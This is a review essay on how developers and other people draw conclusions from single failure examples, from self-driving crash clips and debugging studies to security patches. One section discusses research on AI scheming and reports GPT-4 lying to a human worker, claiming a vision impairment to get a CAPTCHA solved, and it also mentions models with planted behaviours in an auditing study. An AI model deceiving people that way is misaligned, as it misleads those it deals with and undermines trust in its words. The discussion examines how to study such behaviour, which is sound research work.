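crash rate in a lane = overall crash rate × (share of crashes in that lane ÷ share of driving time in that lane)

Suppose 80 per cent of the crashes happen in the right-hand lane. The car earns points for keeping right, so it may also spend 80 per cent of its time there, in which case it crashes no more often per minute in that lane than in the others. If it spends only 40 per cent of its time there, its crash rate in the right-hand lane is twice its average and six times its rate elsewhere. The crash clips would look identical in both cases, so a reviewer would need a record of the car's ordinary driving to tell them apart.

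Visible features can also mislead because the cause of a failure, such as a faulty sensor, may not appear in the clips. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in what the public knows about generative AI. In their survey of 960 people in the United States, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, most people knew about failures that appear in a system's output, such as made-up facts, but many were unaware of problems that begin with how developers collect and use data. Developers should know more about such problems than the public does, but they too start with the output when all they have is a recording.

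### Prompts revised after a single reply

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked ten people who were not AI experts to improve a chatbot that guides users through a recipe, and observed people generalising from single cases as they worked. The participants could not retrain the underlying language model, but they could change its prompt, the written instructions it receives before each conversation.

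Participants mostly worked by trial and error, talking to the chatbot until it did something they disliked, then changing the prompt and trying again. If the new instruction worked once, they tended to assume it would keep working and moved on. After a single failure, they often concluded that the chatbot couldn't do what they wanted, when different wording might have worked. They also expected the chatbot to respond to instructions as a person would, which is similar to the projection that Dreyfuss and Raux measured.

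A single reply is particularly weak evidence here because a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. Suppose one instruction works in 70 per cent of conversations and another works in 40 per cent. Someone who tries the better instruction once has a 30 per cent chance of seeing it fail, and might then abandon it. If they try each instruction once, there is a 12 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.4) that the better one fails and the worse one works.

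The study had no comparison group, and current language models follow instructions much more reliably than the one its participants used. It is therefore better evidence of how people test a change than of how often they would now end up with a bad prompt. But it is one of the few studies here in which people acted on their conclusions, and it shows them overgeneralising in both directions.

### Lessons from a chimpanzee

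The same problem has led to a dispute among AI researchers about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what a system's developers or users want. Much of the public discussion has centred on striking transcripts in which a language model appears to lie or plot. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers relied too heavily on anecdotes, were too ready to see human traits in animals, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. It warns researchers studying scheming against repeating these mistakes.

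Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some American Sign Language, signed "water" and then "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have been signing separately about the water and the bird. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many other pairs of signs she made, including the meaningless ones. If people record only the impressive pairs, even random signing will eventually produce a convincing collection.

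AI transcripts raise the same difficulty. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half-jokingly, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. We can't tell from the transcript how often GPT-4 would lie in such a situation, or whether it would have got that far without the researchers' help in setting up the test.

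The reply to Summerfield and colleagues is that one example is enough to establish some claims. A single case showed that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie to a stranger, however often it replied honestly. If a behaviour is dangerous enough, knowing that it can happen at all may justify precautions.

The reply is partly right, but what a case proves depends on how it is described. Researchers can easily verify that GPT-4 wrote a false sentence. Whether the model was scheming depends on why it wrote the sentence, and one transcript, like one crash, may fit several explanations. Researchers can therefore accept a transcript as proof that a model can produce certain words in certain conditions, while still asking for controlled comparisons before they say what caused them. Repeating the test many times would show how often the model produces those words in those conditions, and changing one feature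 at a time, such as the instructions or the reward on offer, would help identify the cause.

### Dismissing a real fault as a fluke

People who have learned to distrust anecdotes can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real warning as a freak event, and some failures are easier to dismiss than others. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) starts from the expectation that evaluators consider more than the number of people a system misses on railway tracks. They may be more forgiving when the picture is dark or blurred, or when the person is far away or partly hidden. Dreyfuss and Raux's model predicts the same leniency, because people treat failures on tasks that are hard for humans as weak evidence about ability.

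Such leniency can be reasonable for comparing the skill of two systems. It is much less suitable for deciding whether a train is safe, because trains also run at night, when a person on the track is in just as much danger.

Explanation can also contribute. Williams and colleagues' participants kept applying a pattern to cases that repeatedly broke it. If a developer favours the pattern "this car drives well", the crash is an exception, and the developer may be as reluctant as those participants to learn from it.

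A "fluke" can also be either a crash in a rare situation or an occasional crash in a common one. Both kinds of crash are rare, but both come from a real fault. A car that always crashes when a lorry joins at a certain angle will crash again whenever that happens. If a car crashes behind one lorry in a thousand for no obvious reason, no single situation will reliably reveal the fault.

It is difficult to judge from one case how rare a failure is. Suppose the motorway car crashes once in 100 test runs drawn from ordinary traffic. The best single estimate of its crash rate is 1 per cent, but by the usual 95 per cent standard, the result is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 18. Over a million similar trips, those rates would mean roughly 250 to more than 50,000 crashes, so even at the lowest rate the failure would be hard to describe as a fluke.

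Running the same situation again can help if the developer repeats it enough times. If the car crashes in 18 out of 20 repeats, the situation is clearly dangerous. If it gets through all 20 safely, the true chance of a crash each time could still be as high as about 14 per cent, by a similar 95 per cent standard. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take around 300 safe repeats. That is easy in a simulator, but a developer who has only a passenger's video of a real car may not be able to recreate the situation even once.

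## How the first bug found affects the search for others

A policy with one fault may well have others. People use the word anchoring for several things that a first discovery can do to the search for the rest:

- The developer keeps the first explanation after the evidence has turned against it.
- The developer looks only for faults that resemble the first one, testing the motorway car behind every kind of slow vehicle but never checking its lane changes.
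- The developer stops looking, because there is now something to fix.

Someone can make one of these mistakes without the others. For example, a developer might readily give up the late-braking theory and still stop looking for other bugs too early. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary programming and from people searching pictures.

### Holding on to the first explanation

Alaboudi and LaToza (2020), in *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, asked 20 students in a graduate software engineering course, many of whom also worked full time as developers, to fix bugs in three web programs of fewer than 50 lines each. The programs came from Stack Overflow questions. The researchers released information in stages to capture participants' ideas before they could test them. Participants had 7 minutes with the bug report and the running program, then 10 minutes to read the code, then 20 minutes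 to edit and run it. At each stage, they wrote down what might be causing the bug.

Everyone worked on one of the three programs without any help. The table gives the running totals for those 20 attempts.

| By the end of this stage | Hypotheses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Using the program | 27 | 3 |
| Reading the code | 35 | 9 |
| Editing and running the code | 38 | 15 |

Participants listed few hypotheses, with a median of two per bug, even though the study encouraged them to list as many as they could. But after the first stage they added 11 hypotheses and edited ten, and by the end 15 of the 20 had a correct one. They also got new information at each stage, unlike a developer who keeps rewatching the same crash clip.

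Across all 60 attempts, with and without help, people who had a correct hypothesis after reading the code had about five times the odds of fixing the bug as those who didn't. Anyone who starts with the right idea has more time left to write the fix, so this difference doesn't show that the others were clinging to wrong ideas. In six of the 20 failed attempts, the person had a correct hypothesis after reading the code but couldn't turn it into a working repair.

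For another program, each participant received two possible explanations of the bug, and for the remaining program, two possible locations in the code. In each pair, one was right and the other wrong. Participants fixed 16 of 20 bugs with the explanations, 13 of 20 with the locations and 11 of 20 with no help. Alaboudi and LaToza write that the explanations made people six times as likely to succeed, but this is an odds ratio from a statistical model. The success rate with explanations was 80 per cent, about one and a half times the 55 per cent without help.

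Most people fixed the bug even though the wrong explanation always came first in the list. This is mildly reassuring about anchoring, but nobody saw the right explanation first, so we can't tell from this study whether the order did any harm.

Programmers can also look stubborn when they simply lack a better explanation. In a preliminary study, Alaboudi and LaToza watched recordings of three programmers who had broadcast their work live. One was willing to change his mind but spent about 20 minutes on an error message, trying several suggestions from Stack Overflow that didn't work. Then two viewers suggested that he had linked a software library incorrectly, and a three-word search led him to the fix.

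Developers do sometimes stick to a wrong first explanation in their everyday work. For *Cognitive Biases in Software Development* (2022), Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues watched ten developers at an American start-up for up to an hour each as they worked. One was convinced that a database-style query was failing because his syntax was wrong. He was so focused on rewriting it that he didn't notice his editor had stopped colouring the code, a sign that his whole programming environment had failed.

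The researchers divided the sessions into 2,084 actions and judged that 953 of them, or 46 per cent, involved at least one cognitive bias. Developers later reversed (undid, redid or discarded) 80 per cent of the biased actions, compared with 31 per cent of the others. The paper's abstract gives the share of all actions that involved a bias as about 70 per cent, which is close to the share of reversed actions that did.

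These figures are weaker evidence about anchoring than they may seem. The 953 actions cover ten categories of bias, and only one of them, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues call fixation, means sticking to an initial assumption despite contrary evidence. Others include preferring one's own code and accepting default settings. The researchers also identified biases from what developers did and said, so an action may have been easier to label as biased once it had visibly failed. That would exaggerate the gap between 80 and 31 per cent.

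In *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*, Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm also report anchoring in a study of 12 people who had to work out a hidden rule from rolls of dice. The researchers identified it by interpreting recordings of the sessions, so the study gives little evidence of how common or harmful anchoring is.

People will probably often give up their first explanation if they can get new evidence and have another explanation available. In the ASQ-IT study, most of the students who could search for new clips gave up theirs. A developer who has only one recording and one theory that fits it is at greater risk of sticking with that theory.

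### Looking only for faults like the first

Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, directly tested whether knowing about one bug distracts people from a different one. They used code review, in which programmers read a colleague's changes before they go into use and can usually see earlier reviewers' comments. Each of the 85 developers, nearly three-quarters of whom had at least three years' professional experience, reviewed one of two short Java programs.

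Each of the two programs contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half the participants saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. Spadini and colleagues expected the comment to help people find the other bug of that type but make them miss the third bug.

In one program, the comment was about a null value, an empty value that makes the program fail when another part of the code passes it in. Reviewers seldom check for this because they assume the other part of the code has already done so. In the other program, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input that produces a wrong answer, which reviewers normally look for.

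| | Saw the comment | Saw no comment |
|---|---|---|
| Null-value comment: found the twin | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| Null-value comment: found the other type | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Corner-case comment: found the twin | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Corner-case comment: found the other type | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant, and it is very large. The null-value comment reminded people to check for something they would otherwise have ignored. The corner-case comment made little difference, presumably because people were already looking for corner cases.

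Spadini and colleagues conclude that earlier comments are helpful reminders and don't stop people finding other bugs. The evidence that they work as reminders is good, at least for the neglected type of bug, but the evidence that they do no harm is much weaker. In both programs, people who had seen a comment found the bug of the other type slightly less often. Altogether, 27 of 43 (63 per cent) found it, compared with 30 of 42 (71 per cent) of those who hadn't seen a comment. Chance could easily explain the difference, but a simple 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of nearly 30 percentage points to a gain of about 11.

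The researchers argue that a larger study with the same proportions would find only a trivial effect. I don't think the effect would be trivial for the program with the null-value comment, where detection of the other bug fell from 82 to 67 per cent. Most teams would care about a loss of that size if it were real.

The developers were not unusually resistant to availability bias, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. After the review, they took a standard psychological test in which words containing the letter T flashed on the screen for 150 milliseconds each. They then judged whether more English words contain T or some other letter, and about 70 per cent leaned towards T. Apparently, people can have this bias without it causing serious trouble in a programming task.

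In this experiment, someone else supplied the first bug, and people may become more attached to a bug they find themselves. Spadini and colleagues checked whether finding one bug changed a reviewer's chances of finding a second, and saw no significant effect.

Studies of people searching pictures provide more support for the worry. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews an experiment that simulated baggage screening, with close to 100 possible target items. Screeners who had found one item were more likely to miss a second if it looked different or belonged to a different category. They were least likely to miss it when the two were identical, such as two pistols, but they still missed some, so differences between the items can't be the whole explanation.

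One possible reason for the difference is that a code reviewer can read every line of a short program, whatever kind of bug they expect. A developer choosing which of 247 crash clips to open can much more easily look in the wrong place.

The null-value result also suggests that the failure examples most worth passing on are those that prompt developers to test for something they had never thought of. A crash that happens in the right-hand lane but not in the mirrored scenario on the left could do this. Another rear-end collision would lead them to check the brakes, which they would have done anyway.

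### Stopping after one find

In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that a reader who finds one abnormality in an X-ray becomes more likely to miss another. They called this "satisfaction of search" because they thought the reader was satisfied and stopped looking. Psychologists now tend to call these errors "subsequent search misses", a term that doesn't assume a cause. According to Adamo and colleagues, such misses can account for up to a third of certain kinds of radiological reading errors. They also occur outside medicine, for example when university students look for Ts among Ls.

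Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, measured the effect with a game in which people look for half-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Some faces were easy to see and others were well camouflaged. The researchers made three versions of each photograph, with the easy face, the hard face or both, so the hard face was the same with or without the easy one. Sixty members of the public found the hard face 58.3 per cent of the time when it was alone and 48.1 per cent when there was also an easy face. Eighteen radiologists did better overall, but their rate fell further, from 68.5 to 50.0 per cent. With so few radiologists, the larger drop may be due to chance.

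#### How big the effect is

The estimated effect size depends heavily on how it is calculated. Adamo and colleagues show that four methods applied to the same data give effect sizes (Cohen's d) from 0.93 to 1.63, all statistically significant.

Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, identified a reason for such differences. Researchers studying what happens after a first find often discard trials in which people found the hard target before the easy one. This removes successes at finding the hard target but no failures, so its measured detection rate falls even if finding the easy one had no effect.

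Hollingworth and colleagues used a version of their correction. Let h be the share of hard faces that people find when the face is alone. Let s be the share of fully solved pictures in which they found the easy face first. If the easy face did no harm, the hard face's score after the discarding should be:

expected score = (h × s) / (h × s + 1 − h)

With h at 0.583 and s at about 0.88, this gives roughly 55 per cent, but the real score was 46 per cent. The easy face therefore lowered the score by about nine percentage points. Without the correction, the drop would have looked like 12 points.

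Some radiology results are less certain. Becker and colleagues quote a study that found no significant effect across all cases and then analyzed a narrower set. Adamo and colleagues report that in later studies of chest X-rays, readers made fewer correct reports but also fewer false ones when a second abnormality was present. They had become more reluctant to report anything, which is different from failing to see it. A developer with one confirmed bug might similarly hesitate to report a doubtful second one.

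#### Whether people really stop early

For a long time, the evidence was mostly against the original theory. In the first proper test, radiologists spent as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one. Eye-tracking studies showed that radiologists had usually looked at the abnormality they missed. Researchers therefore turned to other explanations. Finding a target may prime people to see similar ones, as in the baggage experiment, or the first target may keep occupying attention and memory. In support of the second explanation, people missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared from the screen as soon as they found it.

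Hollingworth and colleagues have revived the idea of early stopping. They point out that total viewing time includes the time spent examining and reporting the first find, which can hide a shorter search. After they subtracted the reporting time, people who missed the hard face gave up after 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy one and 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing. Members of the public who searched longer after a find also tended to have a smaller loss, although the correlation was modest (−0.32).

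Stopping early may have been reasonable in this game. Of the 60 pictures each person saw, 36 had an easy face, and 12 of those also had a hard one. If someone found an easy face, the chance that the picture also had a hard one was one in three. Half of the 24 pictures with no easy face had a hard one, so someone who saw no easy face had more reason to keep looking. Participants didn't know these proportions, but they may have picked up a rough sense of them.

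A developer who finds one fault should probably expect more, because the same flaw in training can cause several. For example, if a self-driving car brakes late because its reward function gives too much weight to speed, it may also have learned to squeeze into gaps that are too small.

The comparison with radiology has other limits. *How did I miss that?*, a paper on accidental discoveries in medical images, notes that the missed second target is typically the same type as the first, such as another fracture. Overlooking a cancer while looking for pneumonia is a different error, because the radiologist was not searching for cancer. A developer who studies a policy's braking and never thinks about lane changes makes an error closer to the second kind. Radiologists also read an image in seconds or minutes, whereas debugging a policy may take days, which leaves time for a second look.

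Few attempted remedies have worked. Adamo and colleagues describe one study in which software that marked suspicious areas made no difference, and another in which a contrast dye made missed second abnormalities more common, perhaps by drawing attention to the brightest areas. Radiologists who described their search aloud missed fewer second abnormalities, possibly because they searched more deliberately.

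### Several faults in one learned policy

Khanna and colleagues had participants look for several bugs in one agent, much as a developer debugging a policy would. They suspect that letting participants label problems encouraged them to think beyond individual instances of a bug, which may have helped them find more. But the experiment tested a review procedure, and it doesn't show whether finding one bug made the next easier or harder to find.

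In *AuditBench*, alarming transcripts narrowed the questions that the AI investigators asked. Each model had only one planted behaviour, so the study could not test whether this narrowing would make investigators miss a second fault.

An experiment on the motorway car could follow the design used with the forest pictures. The researchers would prepare four versions of the policy: one sound, one that brakes late, one that pulls into occupied lanes, and one that does both. Each developer would receive recordings of one version and try to list all its faults, without knowing how many there were. The researchers would mainly compare how often developers found the lane fault when it was the only fault with how often they found it when the car also braked late. The sound version would show how often developers reported faults that didn't exist.

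Making the recordings comparable would take some care, because one fault in a policy can hide another. A run that ends in a rear-end collision never reaches the moment when the car would have pulled into an occupied lane. If late braking ended half the runs before the first lane change, about half the lane crashes would be missing from the recordings, and developers would miss the fault for reasons unrelated to their attention. The researchers would therefore have to give both groups the same lane-change clips. Outside an experiment, developers have good reason to record new runs after fixing the first fault, since the old recordings may contain few examples of the second.

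A few additions would separate the three kinds of anchoring. To test whether developers hold on to an explanation, the researchers could show them a car that brakes in good time and still crashes. To test for a narrowed search, they could replace the lane fault in some versions with one that resembles late braking, such as following too closely. To test for early stopping, they could make some developers keep searching for a fixed time. If those developers found the lane fault as often as people who had only that fault to find, stopping early would be the likely cause.

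If each developer examined one policy, the experiment would need about 375 developers in each of its two main groups to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 58 to 48 per cent, like the one in the forest game. Detecting a fall from 82 to 67 per cent, like the one in Spadini and colleagues' code-review experiment, would take about 120 in each group, whereas their groups had 21 and 17. The experiment would need fewer developers if each examined several policies. Hollingworth and colleagues managed with 60 people because each searched dozens of pictures.

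## What programmers repair when given a failing test

Programmers often repair ordinary programs by working from a failure example, usually a failing test, which pairs an input with the output the program should give. Researchers can read the changed code and judge whether the repair is right, which is much harder with a retrained neural network. The evidence about repairs is therefore better for ordinary programs than for learned policies.

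### Twelve programmers and 27 bugs

Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, asked 11 professional software engineers and one researcher to debug 27 real errors in find and grep, two widely used programs that search for files and for text. The programs have 17,000 and 19,000 lines of code, and the participants knew none of it beforehand. For each bug, participants received a short report, the source code and a test that failed because of the bug. They had to point out the faulty lines, explain how the error came about and write a patch to fix it. Each participant received the bugs in a different random order, with a suggested time of about 45 minutes per bug. The results were published as a dataset called DBGBench.

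Participants submitted 290 patches, of which 282 (97 per cent) made the failing test pass. Two researchers spent about two days reviewing the patches together and judged only 182 (63 per cent) correct. They called a patch wrong only if they could give a reason. If all the correct patches passed the test, 100 of the 282 passing patches were wrong, or about one in three.

| What was wrong with the patch | Patches | Share of all 290 |
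|---|---|---|
| It broke something that had worked before (a regression) | 60 | 21% |
| It fixed the bug in some cases but not others | 22 | 8% |
| It treated the symptom, for example by deleting the check that had raised the alarm | 19 | 7% |
| It changed something that should have been left alone, such as another organisation's library | 7 | 2% |

Damage elsewhere in the program was a more common error than overly narrow repair, which is the usual worry about failure examples. Only 41 patches, or 14 per cent of the total, were too narrow, counting both incomplete fixes and treatments of the symptom.

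A failing test could contribute to both kinds of mistake, because it specifies one thing that has to change but nothing that has to stay the same. Programmers normally use older tests to check that the rest of the program still works. Böhme and colleagues had a collection of such tests for each program, and in one passage they describe running all of them as part of the plausibility check. If the 97 per cent figure includes those tests, the tests missed at least 52 of the 60 regressions. But another passage mentions only the failing test, so it isn't clear how well the older tests protected against regressions.

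Many of the wrong patches came from people who had understood the bug. On average, about 85 per cent of participants gave essentially the same diagnosis, which Böhme and colleagues treat as correct. Twelve people and 27 bugs make 324 possible diagnoses, so roughly 50 at most differed from the majority. Even if all of those led to wrong patches, they would account for only about half of the 108. The students who had a correct early hypothesis but couldn't turn it into a fix had the same problem.

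### A fix for minus but not for plus

A programmer fixing one of the bugs in find can repair the demonstrated case and miss a related one. The command "find -mtime -2" should list files less than two days old, "find -mtime +2" should list files more than two days old, and "find -mtime 2" should list files exactly two days old. In the faulty version, all three commands listed files exactly two days old. The bug report demonstrated the failure with "-2" and mentioned in its last line that a plus sign gave the same result.

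The program keeps a pointer to its place in the text "-2". A function checks whether the first character is a plus or a minus, then moves the pointer past it. The program calls this function twice. On the second call, the pointer is already at the "2", so the function finds no sign and treats the request as one for files exactly two days old.

Participants found several correct repairs: saving the pointer's position and restoring it after the first call, giving the first call a copy of the pointer, or moving the pointer back one place. One incorrect patch restored the pointer only if the sign was a minus, so the original test passed but "find -mtime +2" still gave the wrong files.

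The second failure follows from the diagnosis, since the function moves past a plus sign the same way it moves past a minus. Anyone who wrote the diagnosis down and asked what else it implied would have had a reason to test the plus sign, which the report also mentioned. The programmer may have worked from the demonstration and forgotten the report's last line, but the published example doesn't include the reason.

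### Was the failing test to blame?

DBGBench can't show that the tests caused the narrow repairs. Everyone received a failing test, so no group worked from a written description alone. Such a group might have written broader repairs, or might have struggled to reproduce the bugs and done worse. The researchers also told participants to make sure their patches passed the test, so the 97 per cent figure partly shows that people followed instructions.

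The circumstances may also have encouraged quick fixes. Participants worked on unfamiliar code for a fixed payment of 540 dollars. They had a suggested time limit, although they said they were comfortable with it and took longer over the harder bugs. Only 12 of the 89 engineers invited completed the experiment. People who had maintained find for years would know more about what else depends on a function, and they would have to deal with any regressions themselves.

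Some participants altered the failing test until they had a similar one that passed, then compared the two runs to see what made the difference. They reported doing this in 31 of 270 answers about bugs that caused wrong behaviour but no crash or endless loop. Changing "-2" to "+2" would be a small step for someone working this way, but Böhme and colleagues don't report whether these participants wrote better patches.

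### A verdict, a counterexample or a hint

D'Antoni, Kini and colleagues (2016), in *How Can Automatic Feedback Help Students Construct Automata?*, compared people who received a failing case with people who didn't. The 377 participants were students at two American universities who were learning to build finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine, drawn as circles joined by arrows, that reads a string one letter at a time and either accepts or rejects it. A typical exercise was to build one that accepts exactly the strings in which "ba" appears twice.

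The researchers randomly assigned students, who were building a type of automaton called a DFA, to one of three kinds of feedback on their wrong answers. One group learned only that the answer was wrong. Another also saw a counterexample, such as "Your DFA accepts the string 'bababa' but the correct answer does not." The third usually received a hint, which might describe in words what the student's automaton actually did or identify a part to check.

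Students had unlimited attempts at four homework problems and one attempt at a fifth. They could also try 18 optional practice problems.

| | Verdict only | Counterexample | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to solve a problem after the first attempt | 394 seconds | 245 seconds | 264 seconds |
| Attempts per problem | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Points gained after the first feedback | 2.28 | 2.56 | 2.49 |
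| Score on the single-attempt problem, out of 10 | 9.67 | 9.71 | 9.67 |
| Practice problems abandoned | 44% | 27% | 33% |

Counterexamples made students considerably faster and less likely to give up. The other differences were not statistically significant, and the single-attempt problem was too easy to show a difference between the groups. The evidence on giving up is a little weaker than it looks, because the analysis counted each practice problem separately although the same student often attempted several.

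Hints did about as well as counterexamples, so the benefit may come from any useful information about the mistake. Students rated counterexamples slightly more helpful for understanding their errors, but some wanted more than one string so that they could diagnose bigger problems.

D'Antoni and colleagues worried that students might treat a counterexample as a special case and fix only that. A student who saw "bababa", for instance, could make the automaton reject three appearances of "ba" but still accept four. The researchers didn't count repairs of this kind. The counterexample group made slightly more attempts than the others, as one would expect if students were fixing one string at a time, but chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers suggest that richer feedback may also have failed to reduce the number of attempts because students with only a verdict spent longer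 thinking before they tried again.

The researchers also looked at students who had submitted the same wrong answer, and at what they did next. They present two examples.

| Fully correct on the next attempt | Verdict only | Counterexample | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ba" exactly twice | 45% of 27 | 45% of 22 | 50% of 24 |
| No "b" at the end if the string starts with "a" | 25% of 28 | 81% of 11 | 27% of 11 |

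In the first example, the students' automaton accepted strings with two or more appearances of "ba". The counterexample "bababa" helped them no more than being told only that their answer was wrong. In the second, their automaton rejected any string that contained an "a" and ended in "b", whatever letter it started with. The counterexample "bab" starts with "b", so it pointed to the condition they had left out. The hint described their automaton accurately but in a convoluted way. These groups are small, and D'Antoni and colleagues picked the two examples to show that each kind of feedback could work best, so we can't infer from them how often a single counterexample is enough.

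*Effective Feedback for Introductory CS Theory* (2020) also supports giving students failing examples. A class section that received them did better than a control section on average over five questions, and its students kept submitting until their answers were correct. But students who keep resubmitting until they are right will tend to score higher whether or not they understand more.

Incomplete repairs are much easier to catch in both classroom studies than in most debugging. D'Antoni and colleagues' program compares the student's automaton with a correct one by building a third automaton that accepts exactly the strings on which they disagree. The program can find such a string whenever one exists, so a student who repairs only "bababa" immediately receives another counterexample. The DBGBench participants had no such check, so their narrow repairs could pass as finished. People repairing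 a learned policy usually lack this check too, because they have no complete description of correct behaviour to compare the policy with.

### Learning just enough to fix the bug

Programmers in their normal jobs also stop well short of understanding the whole system. Li and Coblenz studied 12 professionals, seven in observed sessions and five in recordings of live broadcasts, as they worked on 17 debugging tasks. The developers tried to learn "just barely enough" about a system to fix the bug, and avoided methods that would require them to learn more.

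On average, the developers spent 57 per cent of their time working out what was happening, 13 per cent writing a fix, 18 per cent checking it, and the rest reproducing the bug at the start. To check a fix, they tried to reproduce the original failure and considered the fix's risks, style and design.

There are good reasons to study only as much code as a repair needs. One developer was working on an operating system with more than a million lines of code, and knew less than 5 per cent of it. The developer spent 52 minutes finding out which past change had introduced the bug, 12 minutes looking for earlier fixes and 13 minutes reproducing the bug in a simpler setting. The latest version turned out to contain a fix already, so studying the faulty code thoroughly would have wasted time. Nobody can read everything in a system of that size, though some textbooks advise developers to understand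 a system in depth before they debug it.

Developers can also go back and learn more if their first idea fails, as they did in nine of the 17 tasks. The average task took 1.65 rounds of fixing and checking. This works well as long as the original failure is still there. If the repair removes the failure but breaks something in code they never read, the same check gives them no reason to continue. The regressions in DBGBench are the kind of error this would produce, although Böhme and colleagues didn't measure how much of the code people had read.

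How developers explain failures may add to the risk. Li and Coblenz found that developers rarely stated hypotheses precisely enough to test, and relied on looser guesses about where the trouble might be. A guess such as "something is wrong with how it reads the minus sign" can lead to a fix, but it doesn't predict what happens with a plus. At least one developer finished each job by asking how to stop the problem from happening again, a habit that would help.

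Li and Coblenz didn't assess the quality of the fixes, so their study shows how developers save effort but not whether doing so makes their fixes worse. Four of the tasks were unfinished when the sessions ended. The researchers also excluded broadcasts in which AI did most of the debugging, so the results describe people working largely by hand.

Fixing only the failure a test shows would be riskier with a learned policy. A programmer who changes one function can usually find the code that calls it, which gives some idea of what the change could affect. Retraining a policy to fix one crash may change its behaviour in any situation.

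### The place of the fix and the place of the fault

Reviewers cannot reliably recognise a poor repair by its location. In *Evaluating the Impact of Experimental Assumptions in Automated Fault Localization*, Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues (2023) compared the lines developers changed to fix a bug with the lines that contained its root cause. In 136 of 266 bugs (51 per cent), the two had no lines in common.

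Soremekun and colleagues give an example from the spam filter SpamAssassin. The program copied a message into a fixed-size block of memory, and some messages overflowed it. The fix made the program stop copying four characters earlier. They place the root cause a few lines above, where the program reserves the block. Reserving enough memory for the whole message would also protect any later code that used the same block.

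The 51 per cent figure comes mostly from very short C programs, many of them under 20 lines, and two of the researchers identified many of the root causes themselves. The figure may be quite different for large systems. It also doesn't mean that half the fixes were bad. In DBGBench, 90 of the 290 patches changed none of the lines in the agreed diagnosis. The original developers' repair of the "-mtime" bug didn't change any either, but it was correct. It added two lines, one to save the pointer and one to restore it.

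Developers seem to have no strong preference between being shown a bug's root cause and being shown where it was fixed. Soremekun and colleagues showed 76 people, most of them professional developers or testers, two diagnoses of the same bug without saying how they differed. Forty-one preferred the diagnosis with the root cause and 35 preferred the one with the place of the fix, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

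Automatic repair programs did benefit from knowing the root cause. On bugs where the developers' fix was in a different place from the root cause, two such programs produced 32 repairs when given the location of the root cause, and only four when given the location of the fix. But the researchers counted a repair as successful if it passed all the tests, so some of the 32 may not be correct.

A repair's location can therefore give a developer reason to question it, but isn't enough to decide whether to accept it. For example, a rule that stops the motorway car from following too closely would be outside the part of the policy that brakes late, but it could still prevent the whole family of crashes if it applied on every stretch of road.

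### Security patches that leave another way in

Software security has a long record of what happens after a narrow repair. People who report a security flaw often include a proof of concept, a small program that demonstrates the flaw. The software company then has to decide how much to fix beyond this failure example.

Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, examined zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, calls a patch complete when it is both correct, meaning nobody can exploit the flaw any longer, and comprehensive, meaning it covers every place that needs the same fix. The team also counted how many of the exploited flaws were variants, meaning closely related to flaws already reported or patched. It did this for 2020, for the first half of 2022 (Stone, 2022),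 and for all of 2022 in *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023).

| Period | Exploited zero-days detected | Variants of earlier flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| January to mid-June 2022 | 18 | at least 9 (50%) |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 (41%) |

These figures don't show how often a patch had blocked only the demonstrated path. Stone writes that this happens "many times" but gives no total. For the first half of 2022, she names two clear cases among the nine variants, one in Windows and one in Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser. In both, the patch blocked the path that the proof of concept took, and attackers reached the same flaw by another path. A third case, on Apple's iOS, resembles the "-mtime" bug because the patch set an upper limit on a size but no lower limit.

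Attributing every variant to a narrow repair would exaggerate the problem. In two of the nine, an earlier patch had fixed the flaw but a later change undid it. One of the six from 2020 was in Apple's copy of some font software, six years after someone reported a similar flaw in Microsoft's copy, and Stone doubts that Apple could have been expected to notice.

The 2020 review describes several failed repairs, including one in FreeType, a library that displays fonts. The program read the width and height of an image and shortened these numbers to fit a smaller storage space, so a width of 65,540, for example, would become 4. It then used the shortened numbers to reserve memory but read in the image at its full size. After a related flaw was discovered in 2014, the library's developers added a check for images that were too large, but they applied it to the shortened numbers. Attackers exploited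 this mistake in 2020. The new patch applied the same check to the original numbers. Stone points out that doing this in 2014 would have prevented both flaws, so the place of the fix did matter in this case.

Chrome had both of the main problems found in DBGBench. A patch for its JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, checked for a bad value at the start of a loop, but a program could still produce that value by changing a number inside the loop. A second, more cautious patch prevented this but introduced a new security flaw. A 2019 Microsoft patch for Internet Explorer failed in a more basic way, because it didn't even stop a demonstration of the flaw it was supposed to fix. It was therefore not a plausible repair, and rerunning the demonstration would have shown this.

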